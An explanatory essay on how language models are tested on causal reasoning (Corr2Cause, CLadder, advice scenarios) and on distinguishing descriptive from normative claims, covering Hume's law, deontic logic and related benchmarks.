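Seeing people eat ice cream raises the probability of a hot day from 50% to 80%. If we hand out free ice cream every day, seeing people eat it is no evidence about the weather, so the probability stays at 50%. The probability of a drowning is 0.055 whether we hand out ice cream or ban it, so ice cream has no effect on drowning.

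A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Even a perfect experiment may not show whether such a claim is true. Suppose that half of the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. If Ann took the drug and recovered, she would have recovered without it in the first case but not in the second. Telling which case is true requires some knowledge of how the drug works.

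### What correlations can establish

Correlations among three or more things sometimes reveal causes, though a correlation between two things alone does not. For example, two people toss fair coins, A and C, in separate rooms, and a bell, B, rings if at least one coin lands heads. The coins are independent of each other, but each correlates with the bell. Once we know that the bell rang, the coins become dependent, because if A landed tails, C must have landed heads. On the usual assumptions, the only explanation for this pattern is that A and C both cause B. A common effect like B is called a *collider*.

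Now suppose that A and C are correlated but become independent once we know B. Three causal structures fit this pattern.

| Structure | Example | What changes if we intervene on B |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | Rain (A) raises a river (B), which floods a road (C). | Only C |
| A ← B ← C | Rain (C) raises a river (B), which floods a road (A). | Only A |
| A ← B → C | Hot weather (B) increases ice cream sales (A) and drownings (C). | Both |

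Intervening on B would distinguish the three structures, but the correlations alone can't. Structures that imply the same pattern of dependence and independence are called *Markov equivalent*.

These inferences depend on assumptions, including that there are no hidden common causes. In the coin pattern, one unobserved factor might influence both A and B, while another influences both C and B. The correlations would then look the same even if neither A nor C affected B. It would still follow that B causes neither A nor C.

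Another assumption is *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only because of the causal structure, never because several influences happen to cancel out. Suppose the bell rings exactly when the two coins match. It then rings half the time whether A lands heads or tails, so A and the bell are uncorrelated, and so are C and the bell. A reasoner who assumed faithfulness would conclude that neither coin affects the bell, although together they determine whether it rings.

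### Testing the formal problem

Tests need to measure separately whether a model can state that correlation does not imply causation, work out which causal claims follow from a set of correlations, and identify an unsupported causal claim in an ordinary text when the prompt doesn't ask about causes. A model may be able to do the first but not the second, or the first two but not the third.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a benchmark that tests the formal problem. A program generated the questions in four steps.

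1. It generated every distinct causal structure with two to six variables and no loops, 6,325 in all.
2. It worked out which variables are independent in each structure, and sorted the structures into 2,376 groups of equivalent ones.
3. It described each group's correlations in sentences such as "A correlates with B", adding that the system has no hidden variables.
4. It paired each description with causal claims such as "A directly causes B", and marked a claim as valid only if it holds in every structure in the group.

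For example, if A and C are independent only given B, three causal structures are possible. A directly causes B in just one of them, so the claim "A directly causes B" counts as invalid. The benchmark contains 207,972 such items.

Only about 15% of the test items are valid, so a model that knew nothing but the slogan and rejected every causal claim would be right about 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted claims that are valid) with recall (the share of valid claims that the model accepts):

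F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Of the 17 models in the 2023 study, the best scored 33.4 out of 100 and GPT-4 scored 29.1. A model that accepts every claim would score 26.4, and one that rejects every claim would score 0. One version of GPT-3 accepted every claim, and another rejected every claim.

Jin and colleagues then trained models on the benchmark's own training items. The best, a version of the small model RoBERTa, scored 94.7. Its score fell to 67.9 when the team renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y, and to 55.5 when they reworded the claims. GPT2-Large fell further with the new letters, from 94.3 to 32.0. Neither renaming the variables nor rewording the claims changes what causes what, so these models had learned to rely partly on the letters and the phrasing.

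### Reasoning models on Corr2Cause

Reasoning models from 2025 did much better. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave models a prompt that explained the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causes from correlations. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or given some of the others. Next, it identifies common effects. In the coin example, A and C are independent when B is unknown, so the algorithm removes the link between them and then draws arrows from both to B. Finally, it finds which remaining links can point only one way.

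With this prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.3 and DeepSeek-R1 64.6. When Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar split the work into four prompts, each using the result of the one before, the scores rose to 83.8 and 79.8. An earlier method, PC-SubQ, used eight steps, but they report that most models scored below 50 with it.

With four prompts, o3-mini almost always found the right links and common effects. It had more trouble deciding whether a claim held in every structure that remained possible. Its precision was 90.9% and its recall 77.8%, which implies that it wrongly rejected about 40 valid claims and wrongly accepted about 14 invalid ones, so it inferred causes somewhat too rarely.

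These scores show how well the models apply a method they are given, not whether they would use it unprompted. The benchmark and its answers have also been public since 2023, so some of the items may have been in the models' training data. Repeating the test with renamed variables would help check this. No Corr2Cause scores seem to have been published for the leading models of 2026.

### Calculating effects

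Another test gives the model the causal structure and asks it to calculate an effect. In *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2024), Jin treats this as a separate skill from finding the structure. In 2023, Jin and other co-authors released CLadder, a benchmark of 10,112 yes-or-no questions at three levels taken from Pearl. The examples below are adapted from *CRAwDAD* (2025), which used the benchmark.

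| Level | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Do students who drink more coffee get higher test scores? | 3,160 |
| Doing | If we make students drink coffee before an exam, will their scores improve? | 3,160 |
| Imagining | A student drank coffee before his exam. Would his score have been lower if he hadn't? | 3,792 |

Each question states which things affect which and usually gives some probabilities. To stop models from relying on common sense, some versions describe implausible causes, such as ear shape affecting tar in the lungs, and others use invented words. Guessing would get 50% of the answers right. In the original tests, GPT-3.5 got 52.2% and GPT-4 got 62.0%, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026).

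Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 94.7% right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.5%. Without reasoning, they got 81.4% and 84.4%. But a random forest, a simple statistical model with no understanding of language, got 86.8% after training on other questions from the same program. It used only features such as the question's length, the first two probabilities and whether phrases like "more likely" appeared.

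Many CLadder questions have such shortcuts. Some give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, then ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer. In the beach example, that comparison would give the wrong answer, because 8.2% is higher than 2.8% but ice cream has no effect. Most of these questions therefore don't test whether a model can recognise confounding.

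### Do the leading models use the shortcuts?

Clarke and colleagues think leading models have probably learned these shortcuts from the many copies of CLadder online. Deleting the background or the causal structure from the questions lowered five leading models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the team also deleted the probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Changing "hard-working" to "working" in one question reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about 0% over repeated attempts.

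The deletions are good evidence against the benchmark but weaker evidence about the models. A competent reasoner can often guess a missing causal structure from the story, and common sense may suggest which way an effect goes when the numbers are missing. When the questions were intact, GPT-5.5 did just as well on stories that defied common sense as on the others.

The results for particular types of question also count against the idea that the models mainly use shortcuts.

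| Type of question | Random forest (%) | GPT-5.5, with reasoning (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| False correlations caused by looking only at cases with a common effect | 100.0 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Counterfactuals without probabilities | 48.6 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All types | 86.8 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

The questions about common effects have the easiest shortcut. The answer is always no if the question asks whether one thing affects another, and yes if it asks whether one thing does *not* affect another. GPT-5.6 Sol got 30% of these questions wrong, so it evidently hadn't learned this rule. On the counterfactual questions, the random forest did no better than chance while both reasoning models got over 93% right, so the models must have used something other than the forest's features.

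Clarke and colleagues also tested models on CounterBench, another benchmark of counterfactual questions, prompting them to answer in one word. All the OpenAI models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. Their success on CLadder may not carry over to similar problems. But it would be odd for such different models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, to be equally bad at these questions, so the prompt or the scoring may also be at fault. The random forest scored 79.1%, which suggests that CounterBench has shortcuts of its own and that the leading models weren't using them.

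A better test would use pairs of questions with the same numbers but different causal structures. Both versions could state that drownings happen on 8.2% of ice-cream days and 2.8% of other days. One would add that ice cream affects swimmers and that nothing affects both ice cream sales and drownings. The other would add that the weather affects both sales and drownings, and that ice cream has no effect on swimmers. A model should say that banning ice cream would reduce drownings in the first version but not in the second. A model that only compared the percentages would give the same answer to both. Without the sentence about causes, the two versions would be identical, so no model could get more than half of them right.

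### Noticing the error without being asked

In ordinary use, people rarely tell a model that causation is the issue. They ask it to summarise a study or help with a decision, and the model has to detect any problem with causal claims itself.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024), in *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, asked three models to act as journalists and write catchy headlines for 100 abstracts about spurious correlations. One abstract linked UFO sightings in Utah with patents granted in the United States. GPT-4o mini presented a correlation as causal in 35% of its headlines and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less often, at a rate close to the 22% an earlier study found in press releases written by people. When the user wrongly described the finding as causal, all three models made the mistake more often, especially GPT-4o mini.

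Newer models have replaced all three, and the task makes the results hard to interpret. For example, "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" counts as a causal headline, but its writer may well have recognised that the correlation was absurd and been joking. Plausible correlations, such as one between a diet and heart disease, would make a better test because readers might believe the headline.

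When a model overstates the findings of a real study, it may be repeating the researchers' own overstatement. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used a language model to classify the conclusions of 81,132 studies that had observed people without intervening, and found a causal claim in 31.0% of them. Testers should therefore compare a summary with both the paper's wording and the study's design. If the paper says that coffee drinkers "had fewer strokes" and the summary says that coffee "prevents strokes", the model added the error. If the paper also says "prevents", the summary is faithful, but the model could have warned the reader.

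### Advice to managers

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested more recent models with six scenarios about companies adopting AI, each with a correlation that doesn't establish a cause. In one, firms that use AI agents hold fewer meetings, but they may have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings. Some prompts asked the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", while others gave the same data and asked for help with a management decision. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or the lack of a control group. Okumura also tried following the request for advice with a one-sentence reminder to reconsider the judgment in terms of causal relationships.

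| Model | Asked about causal relationships (% cautious) | Asked for advice (% cautious) | After the reminder (% cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0 | 18.3 | 98.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 93.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 6.7 | 73.3 |

The models could evidently identify the problems, but they seldom did so when users asked for advice. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to introduce AI. In the other five scenarios, users asked for something more definite, such as how to present a proposal at a management meeting, and only one of those 200 responses was cautious.

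Okumura suggests that models trained to be helpful hold back their doubts when a user wants a recommendation. That fits the results, but testing it would require comparing models with different training. The study is small, and its scoring may have missed some sensible advice. For example, a suggestion to try the software in a small pilot first would count as cautious only if it mentioned a comparison group or another explanation for the data. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the responses, including its own. Okumura checked the scores for 50 of Opus 4.7's responses and agreed with 90% of them.

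Every scenario called for caution, so a model that always warned about confounders would have got a perfect score. A fairer test would pair each scenario with one in which the company randomly chose which teams got the software. A large enough difference between the teams would then be good evidence of an effect, and a warning about confounders would be a mistake.

A model can also make mistakes in causal analysis when it has to interpret the data itself. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) describes a case in which the brand label on a drink could mislead models. In the data, the label had no effect on health, while people's lifestyle and health awareness were confounders. In another case, a model could mistake random variation for a real effect.

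### What counts as a cause

Even a model that answers every counterfactual question correctly may not identify causes the way people do. Suppose the mains supply keeps a freezer cold, and a standby generator would start if the mains failed. The mains supply is a cause of the freezer staying cold, even though the generator would have kept it cold if the mains had failed. Such cases, which philosophers call *early preemption*, are a problem for a simple version of the philosopher David Lewis's theory, on which C causes E only if E would not have happened without C.

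In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) turned cases like this into a test. Neuron diagrams, which Lewis popularised, show events as circles that can trigger or block one another. Vervoort and Nikolaev described the diagrams in words, using letters for the events, and asked models whether the last event happens and what causes it. They gave 25 diagrams to ChatGPT between 2023 and early 2024, and tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in February 2025.

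They report that the models could already identify causes correctly in cases that philosophers dispute. They describe this as a demonstration of the method, not a large statistical experiment. The models may also have seen discussions of the best-known diagrams in training.

The answer key relies on intuitions, mostly those recorded in a book by the philosophers L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, who concluded that no existing definition of causation succeeds. Vervoort and Nikolaev propose a new definition that agrees with intuition in all the diagrams they studied. Without an accepted definition, the safest test cases are those on which people's intuitions agree, such as the freezer.

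Two questions about the freezer can show how a model identifies causes. Let C mean that the mains is on, D that mains current reaches the freezer, A that the generator is on standby, and B that the generator is running.

| Rule for naming causes | Mains on | Mains off |
|---|---|---|
| People's usual judgement | C and D | A and B |
| Name whatever the freezer would not have stayed cold without | D only | A and B |
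| Name every earlier event | A, C and D | A and B |

When the mains is on, the generator can't start. If the current then failed to reach the freezer, the freezer would warm up, which is why D, but not C, counts as a cause under the simple counterfactual rule. The version with the mains off can't distinguish between the three rules, but it shows whether a model that leaves out the generator in one case will recognise it as a cause when it is powering the freezer.

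## Telling descriptive claims from normative claims

A council that knows what causes drownings still has to decide what to do about them. "Lifeguards would save two swimmers a year" is a *descriptive claim*, which is about how things are, were or will be. "The council ought to hire lifeguards" is a *normative claim*, which is about what someone ought to do, believe or value. Concluding the second from the first requires a further judgement, for example that saving two lives is worth the cost.

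In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality switch from "is" to "ought" without warning. They start by proving that God exists or making observations about human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then suddenly every sentence has an "ought" or an "ought not". Hume thought this small change was very important because "ought" expresses a new relation, and he found it inconceivable that this relation could simply follow from entirely different ones. Later philosophers turned the remark into a rule, often called Hume's law, that no "ought" follows from an "is". They still disagree about whether Hume meant anything so strong.

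### Four errors

People can confuse the two kinds of claim in several ways, and each needs its own test items.

| Error | Item | Good answer | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deriving an "ought" from facts alone | The new boiler uses less gas than the old one. Does it follow from this alone that the school ought to install it? | No, unless the school ought to install whichever boiler uses less gas. | Yes |
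| Treating the common or natural as good | Nearly everyone in the office works through lunch. Is it good to work through lunch? | Their habit doesn't settle that. | Yes, it's normal. |
| Reading a report of a norm as its endorsement | The Harrows hold that one must never whistle indoors. Is it wrong to whistle indoors? | The Harrows think so, but that doesn't make it wrong. | Yes |
| Letting what ought to be colour what is | The guard is required to lock the safe every night. Did he lock it last night? | There is no way to tell. | Yes |

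Inferring that something is good because it is common is a special case of deriving an "ought" from facts, but it needs a different test. Someone who has overlooked the gap in the boiler argument will usually see it when asked what is missing, whereas someone who believes that whatever is common is good will offer that belief as the missing premise. The tester then has to ask whether the premise is true. The test items also need care, because a practice's popularity is sometimes a good reason to follow it. If everyone in a village avoids a well, they may know something about the water, and if everyone drives on the left, a new driver has an excellent reason to do the same.

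Reports of norms are easy to mistake for norms because English often leaves out who holds the norm. "One must rise at four" is an instruction when an abbot says it to a monk and a description when it appears in a guidebook to the monastery. The item about the safe uses "is required to" because "the guard must have locked the safe" would express a conclusion from evidence rather than a duty.

Model developers can make these mistakes too. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (2023), a survey of research on language technology, lists nine papers on systems meant to give ethical advice. The developers mostly trained these systems on descriptive data and then expected normative judgements from them. If a model has learned that most people condemn an act, its verdict that the act is wrong depends on the extra premise that most people are right about such things.

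### Does an "ought" ever follow from an "is"?

A test that marks every step from "is" to "ought" as invalid relies on Hume's law being true. Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, argued in 1960 that it isn't. He started from the descriptive claim that tea-drinking is common in England. By the ordinary rule for "or", it follows that

tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

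Suppose this "or" sentence is normative. Then a normative claim has just followed from a descriptive one. Suppose instead that it is descriptive, and add another descriptive claim, that tea-drinking is not common in England. Together they entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly normative. Hume's law fails either way. (The added claim is false, but that doesn't affect validity.)

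Charles Pigden replies that the "ought" in the "or" sentence is irrelevant to the inference. We could replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs", and the sentence would still follow from the claim about tea. He therefore restricts the rule to conclusions that would no longer follow if we made such a replacement. The conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot is one of these, but one of its premises already contains "ought". On this account, Hume's gap isn't specific to morality, since we also can't derive an informative conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them.

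That makes the law secure but not very informative, because it treats "ought" as a word whose meaning logic ignores, like "left" and "right". Gillian Russell, in work she began with Greg Restall, defends a version in which "ought" has its own logic. She compares Hume's law to other *barriers to entailment*, such as the rule that no claim about all swans follows from claims about particular swans. "This swan is white" stays true however many swans we add to the world, but "all swans are white" becomes false if we add a black one. To test "ought" claims in a similar way, we change the norms and keep the ordinary facts fixed.

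1. Call a claim descriptive if, whenever it is true, it stays true under every change that affects only the norms.
2. Call a claim normative if, whenever it is true, some change that affects only the norms would make it false.
3. Take some descriptive premises that could all be true together, and suppose that a normative conclusion follows from them. In any situation where the premises are true, the conclusion is true too.
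4. Now change the norms so that the conclusion becomes false. The premises stay true, because they are descriptive.
5. The premises are true and the conclusion is false, so it didn't follow from them after all.

Prior's sentence is neither descriptive nor normative by these definitions, although his dilemma assumed that every claim is one or the other. A change of norms can make the sentence false if tea-drinking is rare and only the second half is true, but not if tea-drinking is common.

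A drawback is that some ordinary moral claims also count as neither descriptive nor normative. One example is "if Ann borrowed the car, she ought to return it", with "if" read as the material conditional. When Ann hasn't borrowed the car, the sentence is true whatever the norms are, so it doesn't count as normative, though most people would say it is. The proof is sound, but it covers fewer claims than Hume's law seemed to cover.

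John Searle's 1964 derivation doesn't depend on "or". With the names changed, it goes like this:

1. Ann said to Ben, "I promise to pay you five pounds."
2. So Ann promised to pay Ben five pounds.
3. So Ann took on an obligation to pay him.
4. So Ann is under an obligation to pay him.
5. So Ann ought to pay him.

Searle assumes that the circumstances are normal (Ann isn't acting in a play, for example) and that nothing more important gets in the way. He compares promising to scoring a goal, which people can do only because certain rules exist. Under the rules of promising, to make a promise is to take on an obligation, so he thinks no moral premise is missing.

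R. M. Hare replied that Searle's argument does need a moral premise. The steps look automatic to people who already accept that promises ought to be kept, but that is a moral principle, not a fact about words. An anthropologist could describe how a society makes promises without thinking that anyone there ought to keep them. If "Ann is under an obligation" means only that the rules of promising give her one, then "Ann ought to pay" follows only if she ought to obey those rules. Searle answered that people who use the word "promise" in the ordinary, committed way have already accepted the obligation.

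Hare seems to have the stronger argument. A gang may have a rule that anyone who swears its oath takes on an obligation to avenge insults. We can report that Carl swore the oath without conceding that he has any reason to hurt people. Searle could say that something more important overrides Carl's obligation, but it seems more natural to say that the gang's rules never gave him a real one. Still, Searle has enough defenders that a test shouldn't mark a model wrong for agreeing with him.

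### Thick terms and missing premises

Some words both describe and evaluate. Calling a man cruel roughly describes what he did and condemns it. Bernard Williams called such terms *thick*, while "good" and "ought" are *thin* because they evaluate a thing without describing it much. In 1958, Philippa Foot used "rude" to challenge Hume's law. She argued that a remark is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect, and that calling it rude criticises it, so the facts seem to establish a criticism.

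Hare's side answers that such words have two separable parts, a description and an evaluation. A person who thinks pompous people deserve a little disrespect can agree that a remark caused offence but decline to call it rude, much as an atheist may decline to call anything blasphemous. John McDowell doubted that the two parts can always be separated. Someone who didn't share our concern about suffering might learn a list of cruel acts but would struggle with new cases, such as telling surgeons from torturers.

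Even if the facts establish that an act is cruel, it doesn't follow that one ought not to do it. "It would be cruel to tell him tonight, but you ought to" makes sense. Testers can therefore ask separately whether the facts make the act cruel, which philosophers dispute, and whether its cruelty settles whether one ought to do it.

Most everyday arguments from "is" to "ought" leave out an obvious normative premise. "That mushroom is deadly, so you shouldn't eat it" is good advice, even though the argument is logically incomplete. Listeners supply the premise that people shouldn't eat things that will kill them. A test that marked the argument wrong would penalise models that interpret it correctly.

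The argument "Closing the branch library would save £80,000 a year, so the council ought to close it" has the same gap as the mushroom argument, so a verdict of "doesn't follow" doesn't distinguish them. Asking for the missing premise does. The library argument could be completed with the premise that the council ought to close anything if doing so would save that much, but few people would accept that premise once it was stated.

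Any argument becomes valid if you add the premise "if the facts are as stated, then the conclusion is true". For example, "if that mushroom is deadly, you shouldn't eat it" completes the argument from "that mushroom is deadly" to "you shouldn't eat it", but gives no reason for the step. A good premise is general enough that people can test it against other cases.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

No published benchmark seems to test the step from "is" to "ought" directly. The nearest thing is a single example from Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. The dataset contains 951 critiques of arguments, mostly philosophical, with ratings by people who know the subjects. One of the arguments claims to bridge Hume's gap:

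1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are all true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the premise about what Dahlia believes already contains an "ought". Three experts scored it 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, writing that the premise was grammatically descriptive but smuggled in normative content through the belief.

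This mistakes a report of a norm for the norm itself. The premise mentions an "ought" without asserting it. If the premise asserted that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, the conclusion would follow from it alone. The conclusion doesn't follow, because Dahlia may be wrong.

The experts gave high scores, 0.95 to 1, to the critique of the claim that all Dahlia's beliefs are true. The argument works only if that claim implies that whenever Dahlia thinks people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a normative claim. Russell's method gives the same result. If we change the norms so that Bertie is free to stay single, Dahlia still believes what she did before, but her beliefs are no longer all true.

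Cooper and colleagues describe this as one of Opus 4's largest mistakes on the dataset and fairly typical of how models fail, because the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. A single example doesn't show how often this happens, and Opus 4 is several generations old. In their tests, newer models generally agreed better with the experts' rankings, with GPT-5 the best, while extended reasoning made little difference. A useful follow-up would change "true" to "sincere". Dahlia's belief would still contain "ought", but the conclusion would no longer follow, so a model that looks for the word "ought" instead of the claim would have trouble telling the versions apart.

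### "Must", "may" and "or"

*Deontic logic* is the logic of obligation and permission. In its standard form, an ideal situation is one in which everyone does what they should. An act is obligatory if people do it in every ideal situation, and permitted if they do it in at least one. These definitions have the same structure as those of "must" and "might" for evidence, but they produce some odd results.

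| Premise | Conclusion | Standard deontic logic | Ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| You must post the letter. | You may post the letter. | Valid | Valid, though odd to say |
| You must post the letter. | You must post the letter or burn it. | Valid | Doubtful |
| You may have an apple or a banana. | You may have an apple. | Invalid | Valid |
| You may sing. | You may sing or dance. | Valid | Doubtful |

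The inference about burning the letter is *Ross's paradox*, which Alf Ross published in 1941. If you post the letter in every ideal situation, then in every ideal situation you post it or burn it. This is valid, but anyone told to "post it or burn it" would think they could comply by burning it, which an order to post it doesn't allow. The inference about the apple is the *free choice* problem. An offer of "an apple or a banana" normally lets you pick, but the standard definition of permission requires only that you have one of them in some ideal situation, and this can be true even if you have the apple in none.

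We can't fix this by accepting all the inferences in the table. "You may sing" would then imply "you may sing or dance", which would imply "you may dance", so permission to do one thing would be permission to do anything.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five models from 2024 on eleven such patterns. Their answer key follows ordinary judgement for the patterns with "or" and standard deontic logic for the rest. Most surprisingly, the models had trouble inferring that something obligatory is permitted. They did much better on the logically equivalent contrapositive, that something not permitted is not obligatory. The table gives the results for prompts without worked examples or chain-of-thought reasoning.

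| Model | Accepted "obligatory, so permitted" (%) | Accepted "not permitted, so not obligatory" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38 | 82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 87 |
| Phi-4 | 68 | 93 |

Some of this inconsistency comes from the wording of the questions. Some items expressed permission as "you can choose to". For example, GPT-4o did not accept that if you must take care of your health, then you can choose to do so, on the grounds that having a choice would make it optional. That is a fair reading of the English, and Ozeki and colleagues recognise the problem.

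The other wordings have a milder version of it. "You are permitted to pay your taxes" suggests that you could decide not to. "You are not permitted to" has no such suggestion and means only that the act is forbidden. A person who heard the sentences this way would reject the step from obligation to permission but accept its contrapositive, as the models tended to. "You would break no rule by paying your taxes" would be a safer conclusion to test.

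The step is also open to dispute in logic, because it assumes that obligations never conflict. Some philosophers think that a woman who has promised to be in two places at once really ought to be in each, even though being in one breaks her promise to be in the other.

Two column headings in the published table seem to be swapped, judging by the text and the printed examples. With the headings corrected, GPT-4o accepted the free choice inference in 90% of items. Llama 3.3 70B accepted it every time, and also accepted every inference like the one from "you may sing" to "you may sing or dance". Unless the model treated "or" differently in the two sets of questions, its answers imply that if anything is permitted, everything is. GPT-4o accepted Ross's inference 60% of the time, which the answer key counts as an error even though the inference is valid in standard deontic logic.

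GPT-4o's score over all the patterns rose from 84% to 97% when the prompt included one solved example of each pattern. This gain is weaker evidence of better reasoning than it seems, because one of the examples was the problem about the letter that you must mail or burn, with its answer.

The models also reasoned less accurately when premises contradicted common sense about right and wrong, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children." GPT-4o scored 94% on items that fit common sense, 90.5% on items with nonsense words and 77% on items that contradicted common sense, although the logical form was the same in all three groups. These scores exclude Ross's inference, which has no items that fit common sense and would distort the comparison.

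### Does the word "must" sway a model?

A model that took its norms from the wording of a prompt would be easy to mislead. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025) reports a test that appears to show this. The researchers added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences that express no duty, then asked models whether the original and altered sentences were "deontic". GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences and 98% of the altered ones as deontic. For four of the other five models in the comparison, the rate rose from 4% or less to between 86% and 96%. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0% to 54%.

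People were less sensitive to the words than GPT-4o was. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), people's average rating for everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

Park and colleagues call this a bias in judging obligations, but a linguist might have given the same answers as GPT-4o. "Deontic" is a technical term for language about duty and permission, and "you should have an umbrella when it rains" arguably qualifies, whether or not anyone has a duty to carry an umbrella. Classifying a sentence is different from deciding whether the person has the obligation, just as identifying what Dahlia believes is different from deciding what Bertie ought to do.

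Their other experiments support this reading. When they asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two other models said yes to almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added words. The remaining models were still more likely to say yes when the words were there. They also wrote 110 scenarios in which someone has an obligation but can't fulfil it, and asked whether the person still had to comply. Words of obligation changed the answers only slightly, and in no consistent direction.

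When shown four labelled examples and asked for reasons, the models called 28% of the altered everyday sentences deontic on average, down from 88%. Some of the examples contained "must" but were labelled as not deontic, so they also taught the models what the researchers meant by "deontic". The study is good evidence that models classify sentences by their modal words, but much weaker evidence that a "must" in the prompt changes what they think people ought to do.

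In their own writing, models use words of obligation less often than people do. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, counted phrases such as "must", "should" and "have to". In short stories written to the same 150 prompts, people used 25.7 of them per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 9.7 and GPT-4o used 7.6. In answers to requests for personal advice and moral judgement, people used about 50, and eleven models used between 13.0 and 33.5.

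These counts are weak evidence about reasoning. A model can recommend something without any of the listed words, as in "the best option is to leave", so a tester who searches its answers for "ought" and "should" will miss many of its normative conclusions. Some of the listed words can also express something other than duty. Hart and colleagues count "must be a witch" as an expression of obligation in one human story, but it is a guess about what someone is. They attribute the gap between models and people mainly to the formal prose in the models' training data. That fits the models' preference for "cannot" over "can't", but it doesn't easily explain why they also use "should" less than people do, since "should" is hardly informal.

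### Describing people as they ought to be

Ideals can also affect purely factual answers. In a 2017 study, Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe asked some people for the average amount of various things, such as hours of television watched in a day, and asked others for the ideal or the normal amount. The "normal" figures tended to fall between the average and the ideal. Bear, Knobe and colleagues later found a similar mix of average and ideal in the amounts that first come to people's minds.

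*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) applies the idea to language models. The method is to ask a model for the average value of something, its ideal value and a sample. The samples often shifted from the average towards the ideal, as they would if a model gave four hours as the average time people watch television, two as the ideal and three as its sample.

A model's sample may also miss the average because the model is bad at sampling, rather than because ideals influence it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when researchers asked models to choose between equally likely options, more than 94% of calls produced the same option. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models favour numbers such as 7 and 42, or values near the middle of the range, and that more advanced models such as Gemini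 3.0 Pro have the same problem.

A tester could distinguish between the explanations by asking about an invented hobby. Every version of the prompt would give the same figures for how many hours people spend on it, but one would add that more hours are better for them, and another that fewer are. A bias towards the number 7 would affect both versions equally, while a bias towards the ideal would raise the samples in the first and lower them in the second. The 2024 study includes tests of roughly this kind, in which the prompt supplies both the true distribution and the values.

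A model's drift towards the ideal is a mistake when a researcher is using the model to simulate how people really behave. It can be fine in other cases, since someone who asks for an example of a breakfast may want a decent one.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested that use with 120 pairs of open models. Each pair consisted of a base model and an *aligned* version of it, which had further training to give responses that people approve of. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. For every decision, the team measured the probabilities that the model gave to "accept" and "reject", then checked how well they correlated with what people did. The multi-round games came in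 four families, and the table counts a pair once for each family in which its results were usable, so a pair can count up to four times in the first row.

| Decisions to predict | Comparisons the base model won | Comparisons the aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games with a single round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models kept their advantage in the longer games when both models in a pair got the same plain-text prompt, and when the prompt explicitly asked for a prediction of what a human would do. But the aligned models did better in single-round games and lotteries, which suggests that the extra training didn't make them worse at predicting people in general. They also did better on the opening round of three of the longer games, before the players had any history with each other.

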